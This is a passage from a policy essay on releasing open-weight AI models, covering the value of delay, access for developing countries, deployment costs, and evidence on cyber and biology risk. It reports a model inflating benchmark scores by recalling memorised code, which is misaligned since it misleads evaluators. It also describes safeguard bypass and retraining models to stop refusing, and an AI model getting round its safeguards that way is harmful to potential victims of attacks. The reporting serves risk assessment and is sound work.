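An analyst who compared publishing now only with never publishing would have approved the release and given up 5.36 units. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) explain in *Quasi-Option Value* that the value of waiting emerges when the analyst includes waiting among the options, so it isn't a separate benefit to add at the end. A person who believes in weighing all expected consequences therefore already has reason to count it.

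The advantage depends on what the developer learns. The table assumes that the tests never mistake a safe model for a dangerous one.

| Decision | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Never publish | 0 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then publish | +0.16 |
| Publish now | +2.0 |
| Wait for tests that catch half of dangerous models | +3.76 |
| Wait for tests that catch all dangerous models | +7.36 |

Waiting is better than immediate publication if the tests catch more than about 26% of dangerous models. If they catch none, the developer has given up benefits without reducing the risk. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* similarly says that, for policy in general, delay gains nothing when further information can't reduce the uncertainty.

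Sometimes people can learn only by acting. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of offshore oil, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough to sell. The prospect of learning then favours some development now. They think this is less common when the uncertainty is about environmental damage, because scientists can usually study a species without destroying its habitat. Open weights involve both uncertainty that researchers can reduce before release and uncertainty that they can't. They can measure whether a model helps novices in a laboratory without publishing it, but they can't fully observe what thousands of strangers would build with it. Publishing a weaker model first, like drilling an exploratory well, would teach them something about this at lower risk.

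Irreversibility doesn't always favour delay, either. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes caution about irreversible harm as paying a premium to keep options open while information arrives, and that premium can be too high. In the example above, publishing immediately would be better if waiting lost more than about 7.8 of the 10 units. Delay can also cause permanent losses. The OECD notes that a government that postpones action on climate change until the science improves may allow irreversible warming. *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments* warns that some opportunities disappear while people wait.

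Safety research, the main benefit Greenblatt identifies, may be one of those opportunities. It helps prevent a takeover only if researchers finish it before the dangerous systems arrive, so someone who expects those systems within a few years will count delay as a large loss. Even then, a short wait for a test that could expose a serious biological danger may be worthwhile.

### Deaths now for safety later

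Many people would reject Greenblatt's trade even if they accepted his arithmetic, because it would sacrifice identifiable people for a gain that might not exist. If a terrorist used an open model to start an epidemic, the victims could be named, and investigators might trace the attack back to the model. If research on open models prevented a takeover, nobody could point to a person it had saved or prove that the takeover would otherwise have happened.

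A defender of weighing can answer that when the developer decides, nobody knows who would die in an epidemic or whom safety research would save. People who die because the developer withheld the weights matter as much as those who die in an epidemic, even if nobody ever learns who they were. Health officials accept a related trade when they approve a vaccine that will kill a few recipients through rare side effects and save many more.

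This answers the complaint about identifiable victims well, but the complaint about speculation less well. Officials approve a vaccine after trials have measured its benefits and harms, and the people who take the risk are mostly the people it protects. No one has measured the effect of open weights on the chance of a takeover. Multiplying a gain by its probability accounts for the chance that it won't happen, but here the probability is a guess, and changing it by half a percentage point can reverse the decision.

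Estimates of deaths from misuse vary widely, but releasing a model that helps amateurs make pathogens is very unlikely to reduce the number of biological attacks. Its release could either raise or lower later AI risk. Someone who thinks consequences should decide the matter can therefore still refuse to publish such a model until there is better evidence that open weights make an AI takeover less likely.

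## The case for open weights in developing countries

A total of gains and losses doesn't show who receives the gains. Greenblatt, for example, measures the ordinary benefits of open weights in economic output, which counts a dollar saved by a London bank the same as a dollar saved by a clinic in rural Malawi. So a benefit that matters a great deal to people with very little money can barely change the total.

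Some people see access to AI in developing countries as a matter of development and fairness. If every company that can train a leading model withholds its weights, most countries must rent AI from a few foreign firms, which can raise prices, refuse service or ignore languages that bring in little revenue. Someone with a copy of the weights is much less exposed to these risks because they can keep running the model and modify it.

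### What governments have asked for

The Group of 77, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries at the United Nations, met with China in Havana in September 2023. Their *Havana Declaration on Current Development Challenges* (2023) rejected "technological monopolies" and said that dominant states shouldn't use information technology to hold back other countries' development. It asked for more equitable access to AI, preferential access to advanced technologies, and an end to restrictions on what developing countries can obtain. Read literally, these demands would cover model weights, but the declaration didn't mention weights or discuss what to do about a technology that could help someone start a pandemic.

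Six months later, the UN General Assembly addressed AI directly in *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), resolution 78/265, which it adopted without a vote on March 21. Member states resolved to close the gap in AI between and within countries, and they called for language models that preserve linguistic diversity. They also wanted technology transfer to developing countries, but only "on mutually agreed terms", which leaves the owner free to decline. On open-source AI, they only encouraged research into its benefits and risks. The resolution shows wide agreement that poorer countries should share in AI, but a developer can keep its weights private without contradicting it.

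In a 2024 policy brief for the G20, the think tank Open Future warned that countries without their own models, data and computing power will keep depending on costly commercial products that are not designed for local conditions and may use communities' data without benefiting them much. It proposed treating open-source AI as a "digital public good", a UN term for open technology that respects the law, does no harm and serves the UN's development goals. A model with a serious chance of causing a catastrophe would not meet the requirement to do no harm. Open Future also wanted standards for releasing weights safely, although it thought at the time that most claims about grave dangers from open models lacked validation.

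Developing countries can ask for different things in the name of fairness. A government that wants cheap AI for its hospitals might be content with a discounted hosted service. One that wants AI no foreign power can take away needs its own copy of the weights, or a local company that has one. A government may also want a say in the rules for releasing models, which neither a hosted service nor a copy of the weights provides.

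The fairness argument also depends on who is withholding the weights. A company that paid to train a model doesn't obviously owe it to anyone, and people who think it does need a further premise, such as that the company trained the model on the whole world's writing. The argument is stronger against a government that forbids a willing developer to release the weights. That government takes something away from people in other countries who had no vote, and it should be able to give them a good reason.

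### Two models switched off

The fear of losing access became more concrete on June 12, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the American government ordered the company that afternoon to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by disabling both for every customer. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, and it argued that other public models could do what the officials had seen. The government relaxed the controls about two weeks later, and Anthropic restored access worldwide (Fortune, 2026).

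Indians had particular reason to notice the order because many of them use AI at work. *The fable lesson* (Yadav, 2026) cites a report that 41% of Indian workers use AI almost every day, compared with 26% in China and 19% in the United States. Indian companies had mostly built applications on other countries' models, which they treated as a utility like electricity. After the order, the Indian government began planning AI infrastructure under domestic control (Kumar, *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*). By November it was considering whether to ask sectors such as defence and aerospace to favour Indian models and avoid foreign frontier systems (Business Standard, *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models in*, 2026). *Why India Needs AI Sovereignty* (Srinivasan, 2026) argues that India must be a country that "cannot be switched off", but that it doesn't have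 to win the race to build models.

Yadav argues instead that India should use the size of its market as leverage over foreign suppliers, because it has too little computing power and no domestic chip industry able to support a leading model. That may work for India, but a country of five million people has no such leverage and has more to gain from weights it can download.

The interruption was short, and Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most customers could switch to a slightly worse model. Still, a hospital that relied on Fable lost access within hours because of a dispute it had no part in. An open-weight model running on the hospital's own machines would have kept working.

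Users can get some of this protection without running a model themselves. In November 2026 the Indian company Sarvam announced a service for running open-weight models, including several Chinese ones. Its customers need only an internet connection, and a foreign developer can't cut them off by closing their accounts. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan think it is fair to ask why a company with government-supported access to chips is building a business on foreign models, but they put more of the blame on India's failure to develop a wider AI industry.

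### China's offer of open models

China presents its openness as a service to poorer countries. According to China Daily, its premier said in 2025 that China would promote open-source development and work with other countries on it. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, President Xi (2026) told a conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing", and that helping the Global South build its capacity would prevent a "new historical injustice in AI". He promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. That is seven or eight places a year for each member of the Group of 77, so free models are by far the larger part of the offer.

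The offer also benefits China. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, lists several advantages, including goodwill, customers for Chinese cloud services and pressure on American companies' high prices. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer sees a rare opportunity for China to make the world depend on its technology, particularly while there are few cheap, open American alternatives.

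Americans have made similar calculations. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations* (2024) suggested that access to American open models might lead developing countries to use rival countries' models less. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it said in *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) that open weights would lower barriers in emerging markets and also give "swing states" a reason to build on American AI. A clinic can benefit from a free model whatever the developer's motives, but the motives matter more for predicting whether the developer will release the next one.

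China may restrict the supply of open models. In October 2026, two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies that companies may not export freely (Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026)). The restrictions could cover models with 2 trillion parameters or more, including Kimi K3, according to *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026). Technology already public through open source would be exempt, which protects existing downloads but not necessarily future releases. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes an account linked to Chinese state television as saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and obtained the right to release models openly, and that the rules wouldn't apply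 to models that foreigners use through an API.

The proposal therefore treats hosted access as the safer export, much as critics of open weights do. Catherine Thorbecke concludes in her Straits Times column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing isn't stopping the flow of open models but wants people to know it can. A country can keep the models it has downloaded, but they gradually become outdated, and if it can't train replacements it still depends on whoever can.

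### What people can do with their own copy

The argument about languages is the most distinctive part of the case. *AI's uncertain opportunity for Africa* (Adegoke, 2026) describes the absence of African languages from large models as a major concern for the continent's policymakers.

A company has little commercial reason to serve a language whose speakers are few or poor. If a model's weights are open, a university can adapt the model itself. It can gather text in the language, train the model further on that text, fine-tune it on questions and good answers, and ask native speakers to test the result.

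Adaptation can also lower the price of using a model. Companies usually charge by the token, and models often split words in neglected languages into more tokens than they do English words. If a question takes 20 tokens in English and 60 in another language, speakers of that language pay three times as much to ask it. A team with the weights can change how the model splits words and then retrain it, which customers of a hosted service usually can't do.

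Open weights don't supply the missing text, though. *South African Voice AI Stumbles on Local Accents, Latency and Languages* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that computer scientists at the University of Cape Town introduced MzansiLM, a publicly available model for South African languages, in June 2026. A team working on such a model needs writing and recordings in each language, and these are often scarcer than models, so Open Future wanted governments to pay for open datasets in neglected languages. Webster notes that Chinese developers have trained political restrictions into their models' weights, which anyone adapting those models also has to deal with.

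A downloaded model works without the internet, so a health worker can use it in a village with no signal. A voice assistant can also reply without waiting for a distant data centre. Running the model locally keeps patient records in the country, as some laws require, and OpenAI gave this as a reason for publishing gpt-oss. But a hospital then has to protect the records itself, and a badly secured local server may be easier to break into than a large cloud company's.

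The value of local skills is harder to estimate. In *Not Even a Producer of Data* (Whitehead, 2026), the researcher Yves Kokou argues that Africans shouldn't settle for consuming AI or even for producing its data. Open weights let engineers modify a model without a foreign company's permission, and they learn more that way than by sending it questions. A 2025 Brookings essay on AI safety research in Africa quotes Sienka Dounia, an African researcher whose requests for access to models have met with scepticism. Users need skills too. *The illusion of African AI sovereignty* (Moloto, 2026) reports a warning that Africa risks "technological subjugation", after South African officials drafted policy with an AI tool that made things up. An open-weight model can make things up just as easily, so those officials mainly needed to check their work.

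### From downloads to results

Nobody knows exactly which open models people use in which countries, because developers receive no usage data from private copies. Download counts are a poor measure of use, since one company's servers may fetch the same file hundreds of times, while a single copy on a memory stick may serve a whole school. The 160,000 modified versions of Qwen show that developers find it useful, but not where those developers live or whether anyone uses what they made. Sarvam's decision to offer several Chinese models is some evidence of demand in India. Brookings reports that the number of open-source developers grew by more than 45% between 2022 and 2023 in countries such as Rwanda and Nigeria, but that figure covers all kinds of software, not just AI.

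Showing that open weights improve health, schooling or harvests requires measuring those outcomes. OpenAI and Open Future both predict large benefits without measuring any. Xi promised to bring a Chinese weather-warning system to 30 countries, but that figure doesn't show how many people received a warning in time, and a government can share such a system without publishing its weights.

A good trial would separate the benefit of AI from the benefit of openness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nurses treat childhood pneumonia correctly in 60% of cases without AI, 70% with an open-weight model on a local computer, and 72% with a better hosted model. The hosted model is better by 2 percentage points in clinics with a reliable connection, but nurses in other clinics can't use it, so for them the local model is a 10-point improvement over having no AI.

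If 40% of clinics have no connection and all clinics see equally many patients, the hosted model gives an average of

*0.6 × 72% + 0.4 × 60% = 67.2%*

The local model gives 70% everywhere, so openness accounts for 2.8 of the 10 points that AI adds overall. A ministry could reach 71.2% by using each model where it works best. Crediting open weights with all 10 points would overstate their benefit more than threefold. The benefit would not show up at all in a test limited to connected clinics.

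### What a local model costs

Whether a free model is cheaper to use depends mostly on how busy the machine running it is. For example, a health service might use 2,000 tokens per consultation, counting both what the model reads and writes. The prices here are round assumptions, since real ones differ between countries and change within months.

A computer with a good graphics card costs $3,000 and lasts three years, so it costs $1,000 a year. Batteries and surge protection cost another $200 a year. The computer draws an average of 250 watts around the clock, or 2,190 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs $438 at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. A technician costs $60 a month, or $720 a year. The total is $2,358 a year.

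Brookings reports that DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model, cost about 3% as much to run as comparable closed models in early 2025. If a leading closed model costs $10 per million tokens, then at that ratio an open-weight model on a commercial host would cost about 30 cents per million.

| Consultations a day | Closed model, hosted | Open-weight model, hosted | Open-weight model, local |
|---|---|---|---|
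| 100 | $730 | $22 | $2,358 |
| 1,000 | $7,300 | $219 | $2,358 |
| 10,000 | $73,000 | $2,190 | $2,358 |

The local computer becomes cheaper than the closed model at about 320 consultations a day, but it doesn't become cheaper than the hosted open-weight model until nearly 10,800. Most of the saving comes from competition, because any company can host a model whose weights are public and undercut the others. A clinic can get this saving without owning a graphics card. The local computer adds privacy, independence and the ability to work offline, and the clinic has to decide whether these are worth the extra money.

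A small clinic may already own a suitable computer. Electricity for a laptop that draws 50 watts for eight hours a day costs about $29 a year. To handle 100 consultations, the laptop would have to process only about seven tokens a second, which many recent laptops can do with a small model. But a clinic that relies on a diesel generator could pay 60 cents per kilowatt-hour, which would add $876 a year to the cost of the larger machine.

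The comparison also assumes that the models are equally good. If a small local model makes one extra serious mistake per 1,000 consultations compared with the hosted one, a service with 1,000 consultations a day would make 365 extra serious mistakes a year. Savings on this scale would not justify those mistakes. But a clinic with no internet connection has to compare the small model with having no AI.

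### Electricity, connections and chips

Open weights are of little use to people who can't run them. Brookings cites a survey of data scientists who use Zindi, an African data science platform. Only 1% had an on-site graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models. Another 4% paid for cloud access, and most of them could afford no more than $1,000 a month, enough for about two hours a day on an old Nvidia A100. The other 95% used ordinary laptops or free online tools with tight limits. The general public is probably worse equipped than these data scientists.

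Brookings also cites an estimate that an A100 costs 75% of a year's economic output per person in Kenya, 69% in Senegal and 22% in South Africa. The figures look too low. Kenya's output per person is roughly $2,000 a year, so 75% of it is about $1,500, and an A100 has usually cost several times that.

Many developing countries also lack more basic infrastructure. In 2022 only 51.5% of people in Sub-Saharan Africa had electricity. Countries in the region had an average of 87 blackouts a year, compared with one in North America, and fewer than 13% of people in South Sudan, Burundi and the Central African Republic were online. India, a much larger economy, has a national AI programme worth 103.7 billion rupees (more than $1 billion) but still depends on foreign chips and software, as Business Today's *India’s AI dream runs on a stack it does not control* (2026) describes.

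Only some of these shortages count against open weights. A hosted service works on a cheap phone but needs a connection, while a local model needs a better device but no connection. If a blackout stops the local mobile network, users lose the hosted service, but a model on a charged laptop keeps working. For a family with neither electricity nor a phone, the choice between open and closed models makes no direct difference, and money for power lines would help them more than any decision about weights.

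Supporters of openness reply that small models need much less. Developers often compress a model to 4 bits (half a byte) per parameter, usually with a modest loss of quality. The table shows the effect on models of different sizes, with download times at 10 megabits per second.

| Parameters | File size | Download time | Hardware needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 2 gigabytes | 27 minutes | A recent laptop |
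| 30 billion | 15 gigabytes | 3 hours 20 minutes | A desktop with a large graphics card |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 1.4 terabytes | 13 days | Racks of specialised chips |

Webster notes that the most capable open models can need hardware worth millions of dollars to run at full capacity. A rural clinic will never run one itself, but it can already run the smallest model in the table.

This reply is convincing, but it limits what the development argument can justify. The models that poor clinics and schools can run themselves are mostly the ones that worry critics least, so a government could block the release of a few very dangerous models and still leave these users with most of what they need. It could defend that decision to them far more easily than a ban on all open weights, especially since countries with weak health systems may suffer most in a pandemic.

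Large open models have some value for poorer countries. A company like Sarvam can host one for millions of people with phones, and a university can use one to generate training data for a smaller model in a neglected language. The benefit of releasing a model, like the risk, should be measured against the best model already available. There might be a strong case for releasing a model that gives much better medical advice in Hausa, but one whose main advance is in designing viruses would do little for a farmer or a nurse. If a developer can remove the dangerous knowledge without making the medical advice worse, releasing that version can provide most of the benefit.

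Model size won't remain a reliable guide to danger, because small models keep improving. A future model that fits on a laptop may contain as much information about pathogens as today's largest models. A clinic without an internet connection needs a model that runs locally like this, but a terrorist could run it at the same low cost.

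## How much open release helps attackers and defenders

All four positions depend partly on how much a published model helps people who want to cause a catastrophe, and how much it helps the people trying to stop them. Researchers have tested models on exams and simulated networks, run trials with volunteers and tracked real attacks. The evidence is much better on hacking than on biology, and it has changed a great deal since the summer of 2025.

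### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. Other developers had mostly reported how often their open-weight models refused harmful requests, which is a poor measure of risk when an attacker can retrain the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) instead assumes an attacker with machine-learning expertise and at least $1 million to spend on computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models to stop refusing, then trained it further in biology and hacking.

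For biology, they gave the model a web browser and trained it on specialist questions, including exercises in spotting errors in laboratory protocols. On four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, the trained model scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one test and lower on the other three. On four further tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, the two models scored about the same on average. OpenAI found this reassuring because it had rated o3 below its "High" level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat.

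To improve the model's hacking, the researchers trained it on 264 puzzles, mostly from security competitions, and then tested it on professional-level puzzles and five small simulated networks. The training barely changed its puzzle scores, which stayed below o3's. Neither model got through any of the networks without hints. Most failures came from mistakes that had little to do with hacking, such as misjudging how long commands would take or giving up too soon on a promising approach.

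OpenAI also examined whether gpt-oss would add much to what people could already download. The retrained version was generally better at biology than the open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. But OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most biology tests, another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model had not reached "High" in either field, and the company published the weights.

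Wallace and colleagues tested what an attacker could turn gpt-oss into, which is the right thing to test before an irreversible release. They probably overstated how much gpt-oss added beyond rival open models, because they didn't retrain those models. But they may have understated how dangerous someone could make gpt-oss, since their training sets were small, their software tools were simple, and they didn't restore the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

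They also warned that a series of releases could reach dangerous levels even if no single release was a large step. In July 2025, OpenAI had already begun treating one of its closed products, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology, so it had reason to expect an open model of similar ability before long.

### What open models could do a year later

In July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model on the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that Anterola and colleagues chose for their proposed capability threshold. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and finished the whole attack in one of ten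 attempts. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI had published in June, averaged step 11, and the best closed models averaged 28.5.

The two studies used different networks, so a rate of progress can't be calculated from them. Still, a year earlier neither gpt-oss nor o3 had got through any network unaided. Kimi K3 may have crossed the threshold that Anterola and colleagues proposed, although one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from about 0.3% to 45%.

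A low success rate matters less if an attacker can keep trying. If the true rate is 10% and the attempts are independent, seven attempts give a 52% chance of at least one success. But the simulated network has no staff watching it and no penalty for setting off alarms. Its designers also built in a path for the attacker, who starts with access to the network. In a well-defended company, the first failed attempt might alert someone who could stop the other six.

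Wallace and colleagues had made a similar point about gpt-oss, which they estimated would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles. An attacker might be able to make that many attempts while searching public code on their own machine, but would struggle to stay hidden doing so on a live system. Open weights are therefore most useful to attackers for work they can do in private.

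### Biology in tests and in the laboratory

Biology scores have risen as well. Even after its special training, gpt-oss was worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols, but AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* now places models ahead of PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing protocols and troubleshooting laboratory work. The safety non-profit SaferAI found the open model GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the closed models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks it received.

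These scores measure what a model can write. Controlled trials come closer to measuring what a person can do with it, which is what matters to an attacker. Researchers randomly assign novices to a group with AI or a group with only the internet, give both groups the same harmless tasks, and compare their results.

How much AI helps novices seems to depend heavily on whether they work at a computer or at a laboratory bench. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of computer work, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it, and they outscored experts on three of the four sets of tasks that had expert results. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting all they could from the models.

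In a trial in the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site asked 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). The core sequence was completed by 5.2% of those with AI (about four people) and 6.6% of those with the internet alone (about five). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%. None of these differences was statistically significant.

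Several things could explain the gap between the two trials. A written question usually contains the facts needed to answer it, whereas a novice in the laboratory has to notice a problem before he can ask about it. He also needs manual skill, which comes mainly from practice. Anthropic's trials, in which AI nearly doubled participants' scores, graded written protocols, so they resemble the computer trial more than the laboratory one.

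The laboratory result is less reassuring than it looks because so few people succeeded in either group. If ten people had completed the sequence with AI and five without it, that would be a doubling, the size of effect that Anthropic treats as a warning, but chance alone could easily produce it in a trial this small. Researchers would need roughly 320 people in each group, four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

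The trial also used models from mid-2025. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025, so anyone can now download a stronger model than the volunteers had. Both trials compared AI with the internet, not with the open models already available.

The evidence indicates that in mid-2025 AI had not turned novices into competent virologists, but it already helped a great deal with the parts of the work done at a desk. Nobody has shown how much today's open-weight models help in the lab. The trials also provide little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the manual skills and might gain more from expert advice.

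### How long attackers have to wait

The capability lag gives defenders some time to prepare before anyone can download a model with a dangerous new skill. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag in hacking at four to seven months, shorter than the six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

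To estimate how far open models lag behind closed ones, testers give both the same tasks, find the closed model that an open one matches, and count the months between their releases.

| Source | Open-weight model | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Just under 7 months |
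| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | More than 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6–7 months |

Open models did relatively worse on the simulated network, where they had to keep a long plan going. AISI treats that comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. Epoch AI later estimated a slightly longer lag, but it used different tests and a different open model, so its estimate doesn't show that the lag is growing. Closed models had also improved sharply in April with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI had warned that its figures couldn't predict whether open models would do the same.

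Developers can tune a model for well-known public tests, which makes it look closer to the best models than it is. The lag also varies with the skill tested. A contributor to *How far behind are open models*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, puts Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 ten months behind on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. However, AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

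A lag measured in months also doesn't show how large the difference in ability is. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The model made some progress, scoring 32% compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but it never reached the final stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The best closed models reached that stage for about 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3's partial progress may be of very little use to an attacker who needs a working break-in.

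Open models can be much cheaper for attackers to use than closed ones. AISI estimated that a long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make 71 attempts with the open model for the price of one with the closed model. For criminals who attack thousands of small targets and need only a few successes, a cheaper model can be the better choice even if it is weaker.

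The lag is also an imperfect measure of the time defenders have. Six months may be enough for a bank to repair its software, but a hospital with old equipment may need years. The lag doesn't help defenders who have no access to the best closed models. And a criminal who can get around a closed model's safeguards doesn't have to wait for an open release.

### GLM-5.3

Z.AI unveiled a much stronger open model, GLM-5.3, in August 2026. In Z.AI's own tests, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, it was level with the best closed models at finding flaws, scoring 84.5% on one benchmark against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. It was well behind at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4% against 78.0%, but this was still a large advance on GLM-5.2. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the model's ability to develop attack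 code had more than doubled since its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

On September 29, Anthropic published its own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on software without human help, an ability that Anthropic had announced in Mythos Preview about five months earlier. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, but acknowledged that defenders could also use the model.

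Anthropic competes with Z.AI, so results from other testers matter here. CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular tested the model on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios. The model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

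These tests support Anthropic's claim that the model is capable and poorly guarded, but they give less support to the idea that it equals the best closed models. It failed ten of Irregular's 13 scenarios, and Z.AI's own figures show a wide gap in building attacks. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the model as near Mythos Preview, but Anthropic has released stronger models since then.

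Irregular also found a reason to distrust some high scores. In a separate test, it planted flaws in well-known open-source programs and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, which can make changes easier to spot. That memory wouldn't help with a real undiscovered flaw, which would already be in the original code. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so the problem inflates scores generally and may not change the ranking much.

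The 64% to 100% range in the safeguard figures mainly shows how little skill a casual criminal needs. An attacker with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing, as OpenAI's researchers did with gpt-oss, so even much better refusals might not have stopped a skilled attacker. Anthropic's tests also didn't measure how many attackers would switch to GLM-5.3 or how much damage they would do.

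### Attackers seen using open models

Records of real attacks avoid the artificiality of tests. On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

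This is direct evidence that criminals use open models and value their low price. It doesn't show how many of the attacks depended on open weights, because some attackers bought stolen access instead, and others might have done the same if no open model had been available. The rise began soon after the release of GLM-5.3, but this is weak evidence that the model caused it, because many other models and tools appeared in the same months.

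Other reports are harder to interpret. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) says that researchers at the security company Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An agent is software that directs a model through a series of actions. Open-source agents can also direct closed models, so the report doesn't establish that the attackers used open weights.

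Known cases are probably also unrepresentative. A company that hosts a model can search its records for abuse and publish what it finds, but nobody can do this for private copies. Investigators may never learn which model wrote a piece of malware. The lack of reported catastrophes with open models is therefore only weak evidence that the models are safe. Similarly, a long list of cases involving a hosted model may mean only that its provider looked harder.

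### Whether defenders gain more

Supporters of open release, including Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance, argue that defenders gain more than attackers when everyone has good models. Their best-known example is the break-in at Hugging Face. The company turned to an open model, which Axios identifies as GLM-5.2, after closed models refused to help.

GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face in the emergency because it didn't refuse the company's requests, but critics worry about that same lack of refusals. SaferAI found that the model didn't refuse offensive hacking tasks either. If a closed provider had recognised Hugging Face as a victim and allowed its requests, the company would have had a stronger model.

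The number of flaws defenders have found is better evidence. Z.AI launched a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel, according to eWeek. This is a substantial contribution, since much of the world's software relies on such projects. But Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software with Mythos Preview, whose weights Anthropic never published. The two totals aren't directly comparable, because the flaws may differ in seriousness and the searches in scale. Still, the Mythos Preview findings show that large defensive gains are possible without open release.

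Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it and users install the repair. Developers of open-source software often publish the code for a repair before the updated program reaches users, which gives attackers time to exploit the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3 turned such repairs to the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders who find flaws faster therefore also have to deliver updates faster, or their published repairs may show attackers which flaws to exploit.

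An example with invented numbers shows how much an attacker's chance of finding a flaw depends on repairs. Suppose a company's systems contain 20 serious flaws, and an attacker without AI has a 2% chance of finding each one, which gives him a 33% chance of finding at least one. A new open model then raises the chance for each flaw to 10%, but the company can use the same model to find and repair flaws first.

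| Share of flaws the company repairs first | Flaws left | Chance that the attacker finds at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 88% |
| 50% | 10 | 65% |
| 80% | 4 | 34% |
| 95% | 1 | 10% |

The company has to repair about four-fifths of its flaws just to return to its original risk. A software company with a good security team might repair more and end up safer than before. A small hospital that repairs only half would be almost twice as likely to suffer a break-in as before. So even if defenders gain overall from a release, those least able to protect themselves may suffer large losses.

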